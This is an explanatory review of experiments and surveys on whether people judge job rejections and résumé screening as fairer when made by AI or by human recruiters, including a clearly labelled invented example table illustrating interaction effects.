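# Public Trust in AI and Human Decision-Makers in Hiring and Job Rejection

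## How trust in AI and human hiring decisions is measured

Employers now use artificial intelligence to sort job applications, interview candidates and, in some firms, reject people before a recruiter has read their applications. Researchers have run experiments comparing how people react to these decisions and to the same decisions made by a person, with conflicting results. In some experiments, people rated a rejection as fairer and more trustworthy when AI made it. In others, applicants rated AI screening as less fair whatever the outcome, or the outcome mattered far more than whether AI or a person decided.

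Findings on whether people consider AI or humans fairer in hiring can seem contradictory. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of gender bias in recruiting, cites an experiment by Choung and colleagues in which workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, judged AI fairer than humans in handling job applications. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) cites Lavanchy and colleagues, who found that applicants rate fully algorithmic hiring as less fair than hiring with a human involved. Some of this conflict is probably real, but some of it arises because researchers ask different people different questions and then report the answers in the same words.

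### Where AI acts in hiring

Employers can use AI at almost any stage of hiring. Software scores or ranks résumés against the job description, and newer systems interview candidates and score their answers. Wang and colleagues distinguish three arrangements: the AI decides alone, the AI screens applicants and a person chooses among those who pass, or the AI makes suggestions to a person who decides. The last two count as human involvement.

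Estimates of how many employers use AI in hiring vary by survey. SHRM, the Society for Human Resource Management, surveyed HR professionals in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026* and found that 39% worked in organizations that used AI in HR and 27% in organizations that used it for recruiting. Among employers with at least 5,000 staff, 60% used AI in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. Large employers presumably receive more applications, so an applicant's chance of encountering AI is likely higher than the share of employers using it. The figures are approximate because the sample is an unweighted panel and the report gives its size as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. Wang and colleagues quote an earlier SHRM figure of 43% for 2025, up from 26% in 2024. That figure appears to come from a different survey, so the lower 39% does not show that employers are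 using AI less.

In a SHRM webinar on the December survey, an analyst said recruiters most often use AI to write job postings, screen and match résumés, and schedule interviews. Of these uses, only screening involves a decision about a candidate.

Companies that sell to recruiters or job seekers report much higher numbers. Greenhouse, which makes hiring software, polled 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries. According to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026), 52% said they already used structured AI interviews, and 73% used them or planned to within a year. Resume Genius' *2026 Hiring Trends Report* (2026), from a résumé-builder company, reports that 58% of US hiring managers work at companies that screen résumés with AI, up from 35% in 2025. Adoption looks slower in Britain. CIPD's *Resourcing and talent planning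 report 2026* (2026), from the professional body for HR, describes adoption of many recruitment technologies as "fairly limited", though it gives no separate figure for AI.

How often AI rejects applicants without human review is the most important figure for studying rejection, and surveys differ widely on it. In MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, 65% of 1,000 US HR employees said that AI automatically rejects applicants before a person sees them, and 14% said that it rejects more than half. *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* (Bramwell, 2026) reports much lower figures from an earlier Resume Genius survey of 1,000 hiring managers, which also used the polling platform Pollfish. In that survey, 19% said that AI screens out some candidates by rules that humans set, and 6% said that it can advance or reject people with limited human review.

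The wording probably explains a good part of the gap. In the Resume Genius survey, the shares of managers who chose each of the four descriptions add up to exactly 79%, the share who use AI at all, so each manager seems to have picked just one. A manager whose software both ranks and filters applicants, but who makes the final hire personally, could have truthfully chosen "humans make all final hiring decisions" and been left out of the count. Both companies also sell résumé help, so they benefit when applicants fear automated filters. Fully automatic rejection seems common enough to matter, but nobody seems to have measured it well.

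### Who judges, and what they rate

A hiring decision looks different to people in different roles. *The future of artificial intelligence at work* (Langer and Landers, 2021), a review of research on automated decisions in workplaces, distinguishes three roles using terms that much of the field has adopted. First parties, such as recruiters, make decisions with the help of an algorithm. Second parties, such as job applicants, are the people the decision targets. Third parties, such as newspaper readers, observe the decision without being directly affected. Plainer terms for second and third parties are "affected person" and "observer".

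Experiments can put participants in the role of applicant or observer. "Imagine that you applied" asks readers to imagine being affected by the decision, while "Anna applied" makes them observers. The difference matters because applicants have something to lose and, as Moritz (2025) points out in *Four essays on reactions to algorithmic decision-making and their boundary conditions*, often cannot opt out of the employer's procedure. Both kinds of study appear in the literature as evidence of how people feel about AI in hiring.

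Procedural fairness is how fair people judge the way a decision was reached, and distributive fairness is how fair they judge the result. People can judge the two differently. A candidate may accept that the better applicant got the job but resent a process that gave each résumé six seconds, or may admire a careful process but think it picked the wrong person. Some studies also ask how well the employer explained the decision (informational justice) and how respectfully it treated the applicant (interpersonal justice). A finding that AI is "less fair" is hard to interpret without knowing which of these the researchers asked about.

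Researchers in this field usually define trust as a willingness to rely on a decision-maker, and measure it by asking people to rate the decision-maker's ability, honesty and good will. These ratings suit a recruiter better than they suit software, since it is not obvious what participants have in mind when they rate the good will of a résumé filter. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found the word "trust" more than 100 times per paper on average, though only about a tenth of the papers specifically studied it. They call trust a contested concept that can refer to the reliability of a system or to confidence in the institution behind it.

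In hiring, a low trust score may reflect people's view of the employer that bought the software. Moritz therefore separates reactions to the system, such as fairness and trust, from reactions to the organization, such as how attractive it seems and whether people would still pursue a job there.

Two more terms describe the direction of the result but don't explain it. Algorithm aversion means rating or choosing a human decision-maker above an algorithm for the same task, and algorithm appreciation means the reverse. The 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues that popularized the first term studied a narrower case, in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In most hiring studies, participants never see the algorithm perform and are only told that it made the decision.

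### The two-by-two experiment

The standard tool is the vignette experiment, in which people read a short description of a situation and rate it, while the researcher randomly varies a few details. To study job rejection, researchers vary whether an AI or a person makes the decision and whether the applicant is accepted (or shortlisted) or rejected. Psychologists call the second detail outcome favorability. This gives four versions of the story, so the design is called "2 × 2".

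A typical participant reads a scenario in which they applied for a job, "an algorithm" or "a hiring manager" evaluated their application, and the company rejected them. They then rate their agreement with statements such as "the procedure was fair" on a scale from 1 to 7. Usually each person sees only one version, assigned at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike. A difference in average ratings that is too large to be due to chance can therefore be attributed to the change in wording.

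Researchers vary the outcome as well as the decider because the effect of one probably depends on the other. Moritz draws on attribution theory, the study of how people explain events, and on the self-serving bias, which is people's tendency to credit themselves for good news and blame the decider for bad news. If so, who makes the decision may matter much more to someone who has just been rejected.

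The design is limited because no one loses a job and usually no algorithm exists. The researcher writes the decision and changes only whether it is attributed to AI or a human, so the experiment measures the effect of being told that AI decided. It also tends to compare AI acting alone with a human acting alone, whereas most of the managers in Bramwell's report described some mixture of the two.

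In polls, most Americans oppose letting AI make final hiring decisions, but polls do not vary who decides or what the outcome is, so they cannot separate the effects of the two. Wang and colleagues used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options that differ in several features at once. Their 1,919 American job seekers each made eight choices between two hiring systems. This design measures how much weight people give to one feature against another. However, every system included some AI and no participant received a hiring decision, so the experiment cannot be used to measure whether a rejection seems fairer from a machine than from a person.

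### Three claims that sound alike

The table below shows average fairness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, from three imaginary experiments. **All the numbers are invented.**

| Invented pattern | Human, accepted | Human, rejected | AI, accepted | AI, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI stays behind, gap narrows | 5.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| AI overtakes | 5.8 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| AI ahead throughout | 5.0 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 3.9 |

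Take the row in which AI stays behind. Among accepted applicants, AI scores 1.0 point below the human (4.8 against 5.8). Among rejected applicants it scores only 0.4 below (3.8 against 4.2). The gap between AI and human depends on the outcome, and that dependence is what statisticians call an interaction. Its size is the difference between the two gaps:

(3.8 − 4.2) − (4.8 − 5.8) = −0.4 + 1.0 = 0.6

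Comparing the drops in rating also gives an interaction of 0.6, because rejection lowers the human decider's rating by 1.6 points and the AI's by 1.0. An interaction of zero would mean that rejection lowers both ratings equally.

Summaries of this research regularly run together three claims:

- **People rate AI above humans after a rejection.** This compares the two rejection cells and nothing else. It holds where AI overtakes (4.2 against 3.6) and where AI is ahead throughout (3.9 against 3.4).
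- **People rate AI below humans, but by less after a rejection.** This holds only where AI stays behind.
- **Ratings of AI fall less than ratings of humans when the news turns bad.** This is the interaction. It holds where AI stays behind and also where AI overtakes, but not where AI is ahead throughout, since there both deciders lose 1.6 points.

Rejection may lower applicants' ratings less when AI decides than when a human does, and rejected applicants may rate AI higher than a human, but neither finding implies the other. An employer who wants to know whether rejected applicants would think better of the process if AI made the decision needs to compare the ratings of applicants rejected by AI with those of applicants rejected by a human. If AI is rated lower in that comparison, replacing the recruiter makes rejected applicants less satisfied, even though the study can correctly report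 that AI "softens" the effect of rejection.

The smaller fall in AI's rating also needs careful interpretation, because a rating that starts lower has less room to drop. Where AI stays behind, it starts a full point below the human, so part of its smaller decline could come from the scale rather than from tolerance of machines. Cases where AI overtakes the human are stronger evidence. The limits of the scale can easily shrink the gap between two averages, but they can reverse the order only if the two groups' answers are also spread differently along the scale.

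Averaging ratings over both outcomes can hide a real difference between deciders. In the invented study's case where AI overtakes the human, the human's two ratings average 4.7, and so do the AI's. A researcher who reported only the overall comparison would find no difference, although people prefer one decider after good news and the other after bad news. A study that shows participants only rejections can reveal which decider they rate higher after a rejection, but not whether the rejection affected that preference.

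Detecting an interaction takes a larger sample than detecting a simple difference. A small study can easily miss one, so a failure to detect an interaction does not show that there is none. In their experiment, Wang and colleagues set in advance the largest change they would count as negligible, then tested whether the interaction fell within that range. This is a more demanding standard than reporting "no significant interaction".

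Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert the gap between two averages into an effect size, *d*, by dividing it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. If the answers in the invented study where AI overtakes humans had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, AI's 0.6-point lead after rejection would be a *d* of 0.4, between the conventional values for a small (0.2) and a medium (0.5) effect.

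## The view that a rejection seems fairer when AI makes it

The most direct evidence for this view comes from a hiring experiment in *When AI is Perceived to Be Fairer than a Human* (Choung, Seberger and David, 2023). The experiment varied whether an AI algorithm or a human decided if a job seeker was suitable for a position, and whether the decision was favorable. Participants considered the algorithm's decisions fairer, more competent, more trustworthy and more useful than the human's. They also reacted more negatively to an "unsuitable" verdict when it came from a human.

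The participants were probably observers, since Choung and colleagues write about "a job seeker" and "a candidate". The experiment supports the claim that people rate AI above humans after a rejection. It does not by itself show that ratings of AI fall less than ratings of humans after bad news, because participants may have preferred the algorithm whatever the outcome.

Participants also thought the algorithm was more sensitive than a human decision-maker to both quantitative and qualitative qualifications. This is surprising, because a common explanation for algorithm aversion is the belief that software reduces people to numbers.

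Some support comes from university admissions, where, as in hiring, many applicants compete for a few places. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of the empirical literature, includes an admissions study in which people rated algorithms as fairer than humans in both procedure and result. However, the reviewers found the literature inconsistent and concluded that such ratings are "highly context-dependent".

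### Six experiments on bad news at work

Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, studied how people judge decisions that go against them. They ran six experiments with 2,794 participants in total. The scenarios were workplace disputes over credit and a bonus, a penalty for a car accident, and an assessment of a practice task. None involved a job application, and Choi and Chao name hiring and promotion among the settings that researchers still need to test.

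In the first experiment, 177 undergraduates at a university in Asia imagined being an intern in a dispute with another intern over credit for a project and an offer to return to the company. The company passed the case either to an HR manager with ten years' experience or to an AI system trained on ten years of personnel data. Both considered similar past incidents, the interns' previous behavior and company policy. The students learned whether they had won or lost, then rated how fair, unbiased and impartial the decider was on a scale from 1 to 7.

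Students who lost rated the manager 1.84 points lower than students who won did, but rated the AI only 0.89 points lower. Among students who won, the AI scored 0.23 points below the manager, a gap that could be due to chance. Among those who lost, it scored 0.72 points above. However, Choi and Chao excluded 66 of the original 243 students (27%), for example because they failed to summarize the scenario or misremembered who had decided. If such failures were more common in one group than another, excluding these students made the groups less comparable. In the later experiments, they excluded between 7% and 18%.

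The second experiment, with 421 US participants, nearly all employed, involved a dispute over a bonus. The result was similar. Among people who got no bonus, the AI scored 0.53 points higher than the manager. Among those who got one, it scored 0.31 points lower, which again could be chance. *Fairness Vs. Sociability* (Choi and Chao, 2021), an earlier conference abstract by the same researchers, reported that people responded worse to AI after good news because it seemed less sociable. The 2024 ratings point the same way, but the difference is too small to confirm that finding.

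Choi and Chao also asked how acceptable the decision was. They report an indirect effect, in which an AI decider raised fairness ratings and people who gave higher fairness ratings found the decision more acceptable. This is weaker evidence than the fairness result, because Choi and Chao could randomly assign the decider but not the fairness ratings. Someone who doesn't much mind losing a bonus may give higher scores on both questions, whoever decided.

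In the next two experiments, which had higher stakes, participants imagined that they worked for a transportation company and had caused a car accident by speeding on the way to cover a colleague's shift. The manager or the AI then let them off, suspended them for three months or fired them. Choi and Chao ran the first experiment with 248 people in the US and the second, which they preregistered, with 638 people recruited mostly from Europe and Africa. In both samples, the AI's advantage in fairness carried over to accepting the decision and feeling committed to the company, but only among people who were fired. The estimates were imprecise, with confidence intervals that only just excluded zero.

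The AI had no such advantage among people it suspended, although most people would consider a three-month suspension bad news. Perhaps someone who has caused an accident by speeding thinks a suspension is lenient. Either way, we can't conclude that AI softens every disappointment. Rejection from a dream job might feel like being fired, but rejection from the fortieth employer on a list might not, and we can't tell from the experiments which is closer to a typical job rejection.

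In the fifth experiment, participants received an actual unfavorable decision instead of reading about one. Choi and Chao had 218 undergraduates click on dots as they appeared on a screen, and told each student that either an AI or a research assistant would assess their practice round. Whatever their performance, all had to do five more practice rounds before the final round. Students who believed the AI had assessed them rated their assessor as fairer than the other students did, and students who gave higher fairness ratings scored better in the final round.

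Choi and Chao treat the final score as a sign of how much effort people were willing to make after bad news. But the students rated the assessor only after finishing the final round, so those who did well might have felt kindly toward the assessor for ordering the extra practice. In that case, the score would explain the fairness rating, not the reverse. Having to do five more rounds of clicking is also a much smaller loss than being rejected for a job.

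### What a reminder about AI bias changed

The last experiment was the largest, with 1,092 people, and Choi and Chao also registered its plan in advance. Everyone imagined losing the dispute over the bonus. One group read that an HR manager had decided, and two groups read that an AI system had. One of the AI groups also read a paragraph explaining that algorithms trained on managers' past decisions can learn to copy the managers' biases. This time, the manager and the AI worked from the same company policies and manuals, so that the AI would not seem better informed.

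Choi and Chao conclude that the AI seemed fairer than the manager, and that the reminder about bias removed the difference. Their numbers support the first conclusion better than the second. Because of the way they coded the three groups, each coefficient compares a group with the average of all three, and not with the manager. The AI group was 0.14 points above that average, and the group that read about bias was 0.01 above it. Deviations from an average must sum to zero, so the manager group was about 0.15 below:

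- AI compared with manager: 0.14 + 0.15 = 0.29
- AI with a reminder about bias compared with manager: 0.01 + 0.15 = 0.16
- AI compared with AI with a reminder: 0.14 − 0.01 = 0.13

In the sample, the reminder cut the AI's lead by a little less than half, from 0.29 to 0.16. If the groups were about the same size, the reported standard errors imply that chance would not easily produce the original lead but could easily produce the remaining lead or the 0.13 reduction. The experiment therefore can't show whether the reminder eliminated the lead, reduced it or did nothing. Choi and Chao acknowledge that some of the initial belief in AI's fairness may persist.

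In a summary for managers, Chao and Choi write that people are "far less inclined to question or appeal" a negative decision when AI makes it. This goes further than the experiments, which measured ratings of acceptability and commitment, plus scores on a clicking task, and gave nobody the chance to appeal. Their concern that "the primary risk is not rebellion, but resignation" is still reasonable, because people who think of AI as impartial may accept a biased rejection that they would have challenged from a recruiter.

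### Would the effect carry over to job applications?

Choi and Chao offer a reason to doubt that job applicants would find a rejection fairer when AI makes it. Earlier researchers had found that applicants reacted better to a human than to an algorithm when they were accepted, but not when they were rejected. Choi and Chao's explanation is that those applicants hoped to gain something new, such as membership, so who made the decision mattered to them when they got it. The people in Choi and Chao's scenarios already belonged to an organization and could lose their standing there, so who made the decision mattered to them when it went badly.

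Job applicants are usually trying to gain something. By this reasoning, the choice between AI and a human should matter more to applicants who are accepted, and Choi and Chao's findings about bad news would not extend to job rejections. But the line between gains and losses isn't very sharp. A bonus can just as easily seem like a gain, and the intern's offer to return is close to a job offer. Choung and colleagues also found that people reacted more harshly to an "unsuitable" verdict from a human than from AI in a hiring scenario, where this reasoning predicts little difference.

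### Why people might accept bad news from AI

Choi and Chao's explanation relies on fairness heuristic theory, a theory about how people in organizations decide whether to cooperate. People can't check everything that an employer does, so they form a rough overall impression of its fairness and use that as a shortcut. After a favorable decision they have little reason to look further. After an unfavorable one they look at who made it, and if it was AI they reason roughly as follows:

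1. AI has no emotions.
2. Emotions are a major source of bias, so AI is impartial.
3. An impartial decider is a fair one.
4. If the decider was fair, the bad news is acceptable.

Choi and Chao add that software seems to apply consistent rules, which makes it harder to imagine a different result. When a person decides, a rejected applicant can easily imagine that another recruiter, or the same recruiter on a better day, would have said yes.

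There is strong evidence that people consider AI unemotional. In the clicking experiment, Choi and Chao asked how objective and how unemotional the assessor seemed, and only perceived unemotionality explained the higher fairness ratings and final scores. In *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making*, Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza (2026) asked 100 people to rate how a typical person or AI makes decisions, from 1 (feeling) to 9 (reason). The average was 8.35 for AI and 4.33 for a person. In case the scale had forced people to choose between the two, they asked another 101 people to rate reliance on reason and on feeling separately, and the difference remained very large.

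Choi and Chao measured fairness with three questions, two about lack of bias and impartiality and only one about fairness itself. Their results show that when a decision went against them, people thought the AI was less biased than a manager, but not that they thought the result was fairer. Someone could believe that an AI bore them no ill will but still made the wrong decision. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a set of related questions, was also lower in the two preregistered experiments (0.67 and 0.71) than in the other four (0.82 to 0.91). Some participants may have been separating "unbiased" from "fair".

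People can also accept bad news from AI without thinking it fair. In a third experiment, Vijayakumar and colleagues told 626 people that another player, a human or an AI, would divide a dollar with them. The offer was always 10 cents. Players who accepted received it as a real bonus, and if they refused, neither side got anything. The offer was obviously unfair, but 49.2% accepted it from an AI, compared with 37.5% from a human.

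Vijayakumar and colleagues interpret this as people becoming more calculating when they face a calculating opponent, since 10 cents is better than nothing. They acknowledge that people might instead accept the offer because they see less moral responsibility in an AI or don't expect it to follow norms about sharing. Refusing a mean offer punishes the person who made it, and punishing software may seem to have little point. The researchers asked about the other player's reasoning only after the decision, so players may have adjusted their answers to fit what they had done. Still, the experiment shows that people can be more willing to accept a bad deal from AI for reasons other than fairness.

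### People who think AI is impartial often still choose a human

People can consider AI more impartial than a human, which might make it seem fairer, and still prefer that a human decide their job application. In *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022) asked 118 people to imagine applying to two companies, one where an experienced HR manager would decide by personal judgment and one where an AI program would decide from large amounts of data. Participants rated the AI as more impartial, with an average of 4.18 on a scale from −10 (the human is more impartial) to +10 (the AI is), but 76.7% chose the HR manager to decide their own application.

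The participants' reasons explain the apparent contradiction. On average, they thought the human gave them a better chance of getting the job. One who preferred the manager said the machine "doesn't take into account my charm". People like impartiality when others are being judged, but they may hope for a little favoritism when they apply themselves. Among the minority who chose the AI, 93% said it was less biased.

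In a second experiment, Claudy and colleagues told 369 people whom the human decision-maker favored in scenarios about hiring, layoffs, university admission and loans. Participants chose the human over the AI 63% of the time when the human favored people with their own characteristics, and 19% of the time when the human favored people with other characteristics. When participants knew that the human was biased but not in which direction, 63% chose the AI. The descriptions stated that the AI ignored demographic characteristics, so participants had no reason to weigh one bias against another.

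The change was smaller when the bias was less explicit. In a third experiment, 318 people imagined being a retail manager applying for a new job. They could choose an interview with either the store's manager or an AI, and whichever they chose would also make the hiring decision. Some read that people in their industry looked down on them, and others that people respected them. Most of those who read that they were looked down on still chose the human, but 41.4% chose the AI, compared with 19.3% of the others.

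These choices don't necessarily conflict with Choi and Chao's findings. Claudy and colleagues asked people to choose before any decision, when charm might still help, while Choi and Chao asked people to judge a decision that had already gone against them. An applicant could reasonably want a human to decide but find a rejection easier to accept if it came from a machine. If so, we can't infer much about whether applicants want AI to decide from an experiment that finds rejected applicants more satisfied with it.

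*Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) challenges the role of impartiality more directly. In its experiment on redistributing money, over 60% of participants preferred an algorithm to a human as the decider, but concern about biased decisions did not drive that preference. Participants also rated the AI's decisions as less satisfying and less fair than a human's, according to Neuroscience News' *People Prefer AI in Fairness-Related Decisions*. In the hiring scenario, by contrast, people believed that AI was impartial but did not choose it. Impartiality matters to people, particularly when they fear prejudice, but it doesn't reliably lead them to choose AI or to see its decisions as fair.

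### Do people excuse AI because it has less control?

Perhaps people react less harshly to a rejection by AI because they don't hold the AI responsible. According to attribution theory, we blame someone less for a bad result if we think they had little control over it. An algorithm does what its developers and the employer set it up to do, so a rejected applicant may see little point in being angry with it. The explanation matters to employers because applicants who think AI is impartial may think better of the hiring process, while those who merely excuse the AI may blame the employer that installed it.

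Jones-Jang and Park (2023), in *How do people react to AI failure?*, found that this effect was real but tiny. They asked 541 US adults to read about either a patient who died after brain surgery or a lawsuit that the participant lost, with a human or an AI as the surgeon or jury. Participants thought the AI had less control over the result, which raised its fairness rating by 0.03 points on a scale from 1 to 5, with a confidence interval that extends down to 0.00.

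Overall, participants rated the AI as less fair than the human, 2.28 to 2.72. Jones-Jang and Park attribute part of the gap to disappointed expectations. People expect machines to perform consistently, so they judge a machine that fails them more harshly than a person, whom they expect to make mistakes. This lowered the AI's rating by 0.10 points, about three times as much as the perceived lack of control raised it. Together, the two effects explain only a small part of the 0.44-point gap.

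Jones-Jang and Park's second experiment included a job rejection, which is more relevant here than a death during surgery. Some of the 599 participants read that they had applied for their dream job, interviewed for about 30 minutes with either an HR employee or an AI, and not received an offer. Before learning the outcome, they read that experts gave them either a 97% or a 50% chance of success. The other participants read about losing a lawsuit under the same conditions. In both scenarios, participants given a 97% chance rated the AI's decision as significantly less fair than the human's, while those given a 50% chance rated the two about equally.

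These results may differ from Choi and Chao's partly because of the questions. Jones-Jang and Park asked whether the decision and the situation were fair, whereas two of Choi and Chao's three questions were about bias. Someone could think that an AI interviewer was unbiased and still feel that it was unfair to be rejected for a dream job. Expectations probably also matter in real hiring. Few applicants believe they have a 97% chance of getting a job, so the 50% version may be closer to how most of them feel. In that version, the AI's rejection seemed neither fairer nor less fair than a human's.

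## The view that applicants find AI screening less fair

Employers are more likely to let software make decisions when screening résumés than at any other stage of hiring. In most experiments on screening, people rate the software as less fair than a person. *Applicants’ Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-driven Hiring Procedures* (Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues, 2023) reports four of these experiments, run on Mechanical Turk. They are closer to a real job rejection than Choi and Chao's workplace disputes because every participant imagined applying for a job. Participants also rated fairness itself, answering the single question "How fair is this recruitment process?" on a scale from 0 to 10.

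### A four-point gap

In Study 1, 249 people imagined they had five years of sales experience in the food industry and wanted to move to an environmentally friendly company. They read a job advertisement from a fictional drinks company, then learned how it screened résumés. In one version, the hiring manager reviewed all of them. In another, a computer program scanned them and chose whom to interview without the manager's involvement. In a third, the program listed the most relevant applicants and the manager chose from that list.

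On average, participants rated the manager 7.95 for fairness, the program 3.79, and the manager working from the program's list 4.97. The gap between the manager and the program is equivalent to a *d* of about 1.8, which is very large for an experiment that changed only a few sentences. Adding the manager at the end closed a little over a quarter of the gap, which is unsurprising because the program still eliminated applicants whose résumés nobody had read.

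The human version was rather flattering, with a manager who reviews every résumé. Applicants hope for this, but an employer with thousands of applications may not be able to offer it. Lavanchy and colleagues also deliberately told participants nothing about how the program worked, because companies that sell these systems rarely explain them to candidates. The experiment therefore compares an attentive manager with an unexplained program, which may be how applicants imagine the choice but isn't always the choice employers face.

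### The gap was wider after a rejection

Study 2 used the two-by-two design with 272 participants. They imagined coming home from a diving trip, upset by the bleached coral they had seen, and applying to the same drinks company because it supported conservation. An email told them they had been shortlisted or rejected, and they found out only afterwards whether the hiring manager or a program had screened the résumés.

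| Average fairness, 0 to 10 | Manager | Program | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted | 7.30 | 5.11 | 2.19 |
| Rejected | 5.83 | 2.60 | 3.23 |
| Fall after rejection | 1.47 | 2.51 | |

People rated the program lower than the manager whether they were shortlisted or rejected, and the gap was about a point wider after a rejection. Choi and Chao found the opposite, with bad news lowering ratings of the manager more than ratings of the AI. People rejected by the manager even rated the process slightly higher than people shortlisted by the program (5.83 against 5.11), although that difference could be due to chance.

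The extra point could also be due to chance (p = 0.095). Based on the reported standard error, the data are consistent with a gap anywhere from 2.3 points wider after a rejection to 0.2 points narrower. So the experiment doesn't prove that rejection makes people harsher on software, but it suggests that rejection makes them at most slightly more lenient. The limits of the scale can't explain the wider gap either, because ratings of the program after a rejection were already near the bottom, which should have made the gap smaller.

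Lavanchy and colleagues correctly write that good news reduces the harm done by algorithmic screening without removing it. They had expected a difference between the manager and the program only among rejected applicants. They count the result as partial support, but the 2.19-point gap among shortlisted applicants contradicts their prediction for that group.

The wording of the email may have made the program look worse. In both versions, the company told applicants that it had "rigorously screened your application with great attention". Applicants in the program's group then learned that no manager had been involved. Some rejected applicants complained that the process was "not rigorous", which suggests that they remembered the email and felt misled. Real employers send emails like this, so the reaction is relevant, but part of it is to the company's claim rather than the software.

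Lavanchy and colleagues got the opposite of Choi and Chao's result because they told people only that a program had scanned their résumés, whereas Choi and Chao described an AI with access to the same evidence as the manager. People more easily believe that a decision-maker is impartial than that it is competent, and the description "computer program" alone gives them little reason to believe that it is competent.

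### A third of the participants failed the attention checks

Lavanchy and colleagues recruited 1,702 people for the four experiments and excluded 629 of them (37%) for failing attention checks. The share excluded was between 33% and 40% in each experiment, higher than in any of Choi and Chao's.

In Study 1, the attention checks came after participants had read about the screening, so the exclusions could have left the groups less comparable. In the other three studies, Lavanchy and colleagues asked their questions about the job advertisement before assigning anyone to the manager or the program, which largely avoids the problem. They also found similar fairness gaps in the first three experiments when they put the excluded people back in. Careless participants would usually shrink a difference between groups rather than create a four-point gap. The exclusions are a better reason to doubt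 the smaller findings, such as the extra point after a rejection.

### The belief that software misses what is special about a candidate

Lavanchy and colleagues attribute part of the gap to uniqueness neglect, the belief that an algorithm cannot recognize what is particular about a candidate. They took the idea from research by Longoni and colleagues on why people resist medical AI. This belief may matter even more in hiring than in medicine, because applicants are trying to stand out.

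The belief has some basis in fact. Many employers have long used applicant-tracking systems, which search résumés for keywords, and Lavanchy and colleagues mention that such a system might reject a statistician for writing "numeric modeler" instead of "statistician". One participant the program rejected wrote that "it really takes luck to get your resume to a real person". Another, whom it shortlisted, felt that "the emotions I put into applying for the position were wasted". But some participants thought the program efficient or liked that it couldn't discriminate by appearance, and some of those the manager rejected suspected the manager of bias.

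In Study 3, Lavanchy and colleagues tested whether people find the program less fair than a manager because they think it is worse at identifying their unique characteristics. The 282 participants rated the program 3.48 and the manager 7.24 for fairness, and also rated how well each could identify those characteristics. The researchers estimated that beliefs about this ability accounted for 48% of the fairness gap by the usual method and 31% by a more cautious one.

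Both figures have the same weakness as Choi and Chao's indirect effect, because the researchers could not randomly assign the belief. Lavanchy and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and in Study 4 they tried to change the belief directly. Half of the 270 participants read an extra paragraph saying that the program or manager could understand the meaning and nuances of a résumé and used information about existing employees to improve the screening.

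The paragraph reduced the gap from 3.93 points to 2.79, but mostly by making the manager look worse:

- Manager: 8.26 without the paragraph, 7.59 with it
- Program: 4.33 without the paragraph, 4.80 with it

The drop for the manager accounts for about three-fifths of the change, and the rise for the program is small enough to be due to chance. The paragraph may have been a poor test. A screener that compares applicants with current staff selects for people who resemble those staff, which might not reassure an applicant who wants to be seen as exceptional. Uniqueness neglect is plausibly part of the explanation, but telling applicants that the software understands nuance seems unlikely to persuade many of them.

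### Reducing a person to what can be counted

Even an ordinary applicant can feel that software has missed most of what matters. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, call this algorithmic reductionism and break it into two steps. First, people assume that an algorithm turns everything into numbers and so loses qualities such as leadership or attitude (quantification). Then they conclude that it can't weigh the remaining facts in light of each other (decontextualization). A process that works from incomplete information seems unfair to them even if it is consistent and unbiased.

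Newman and colleagues mention that Google's People Analytics department once proposed using algorithms for hiring and promotion decisions. The department could show that the algorithms were efficient and as accurate as people, but Google's engineers rejected the proposal, and the head of the department concluded that Google "should let people make people decisions". If Google's engineers objected, unfamiliarity with software probably doesn't fully explain why people object to these algorithms.

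In the first of their five experiments, 199 people read that a company was promoting or laying off half its workforce, and that either its managers or an algorithm had chosen the employees. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the algorithm 4.21 for fairness and the managers 4.92 (*d* = 0.50). The gap was about the same for promotions and layoffs. Participants thought the algorithm considered more factors than the managers did (7.5 against 6.0 on average) and paid just as much attention to things like hours worked and client billing. But they thought it paid less attention to leadership, attitude and potential, and that belief was what predicted low fairness ratings.

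Newman's results conflict with the hiring experiment by Choung and colleagues, whose participants thought the algorithm was more sensitive to both kinds of qualification. The Choung experiment is newer, so attitudes may have changed as people saw software handle language better. However, the results of Lavanchy and colleagues, published the same year as Choung's, agree with Newman's.

Newman and colleagues then surveyed 1,654 employees of a large private university, who knew that HR changes were coming but not what they would be. Each read about a new process for deciding promotions, layoffs and pay, run by either an "HR algorithm" or an "HR team". The process was based on either measurable factors, such as hours worked, or qualities such as leadership skills.

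| Average fairness, 1 to 7 | Lower rating | Higher rating | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Algorithm, 3.35 | HR team, 3.52 | 0.11 |
| What they consider | Measurable factors, 3.30 | Personal qualities, 3.58 | 0.18 |

The two effects added up, so the employees' least favorite process was an algorithm that counted things, and their favorite was a team that considered personal qualities. What the process considered mattered at least as much as who ran it, which supports the idea of reductionism but not the idea that only machines are reductionist. A recruiter who gives points for years of experience may offend applicants for the same reason. The effect of the algorithm was also much smaller among these employees than among the online participants, and only about 16% of the employees contacted took part.

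Only one of the five experiments was about hiring. Newman and colleagues told 213 students that they would record a video interview, that either an algorithm or an HR professional would score it, and that the best would go on a shortlist for future job opportunities. The students had eight minutes to prepare and rated the process before learning that the recording was canceled. Some also read what the evaluator would look for, such as insightful ideas, vocabulary, facial expressions and tone of voice.

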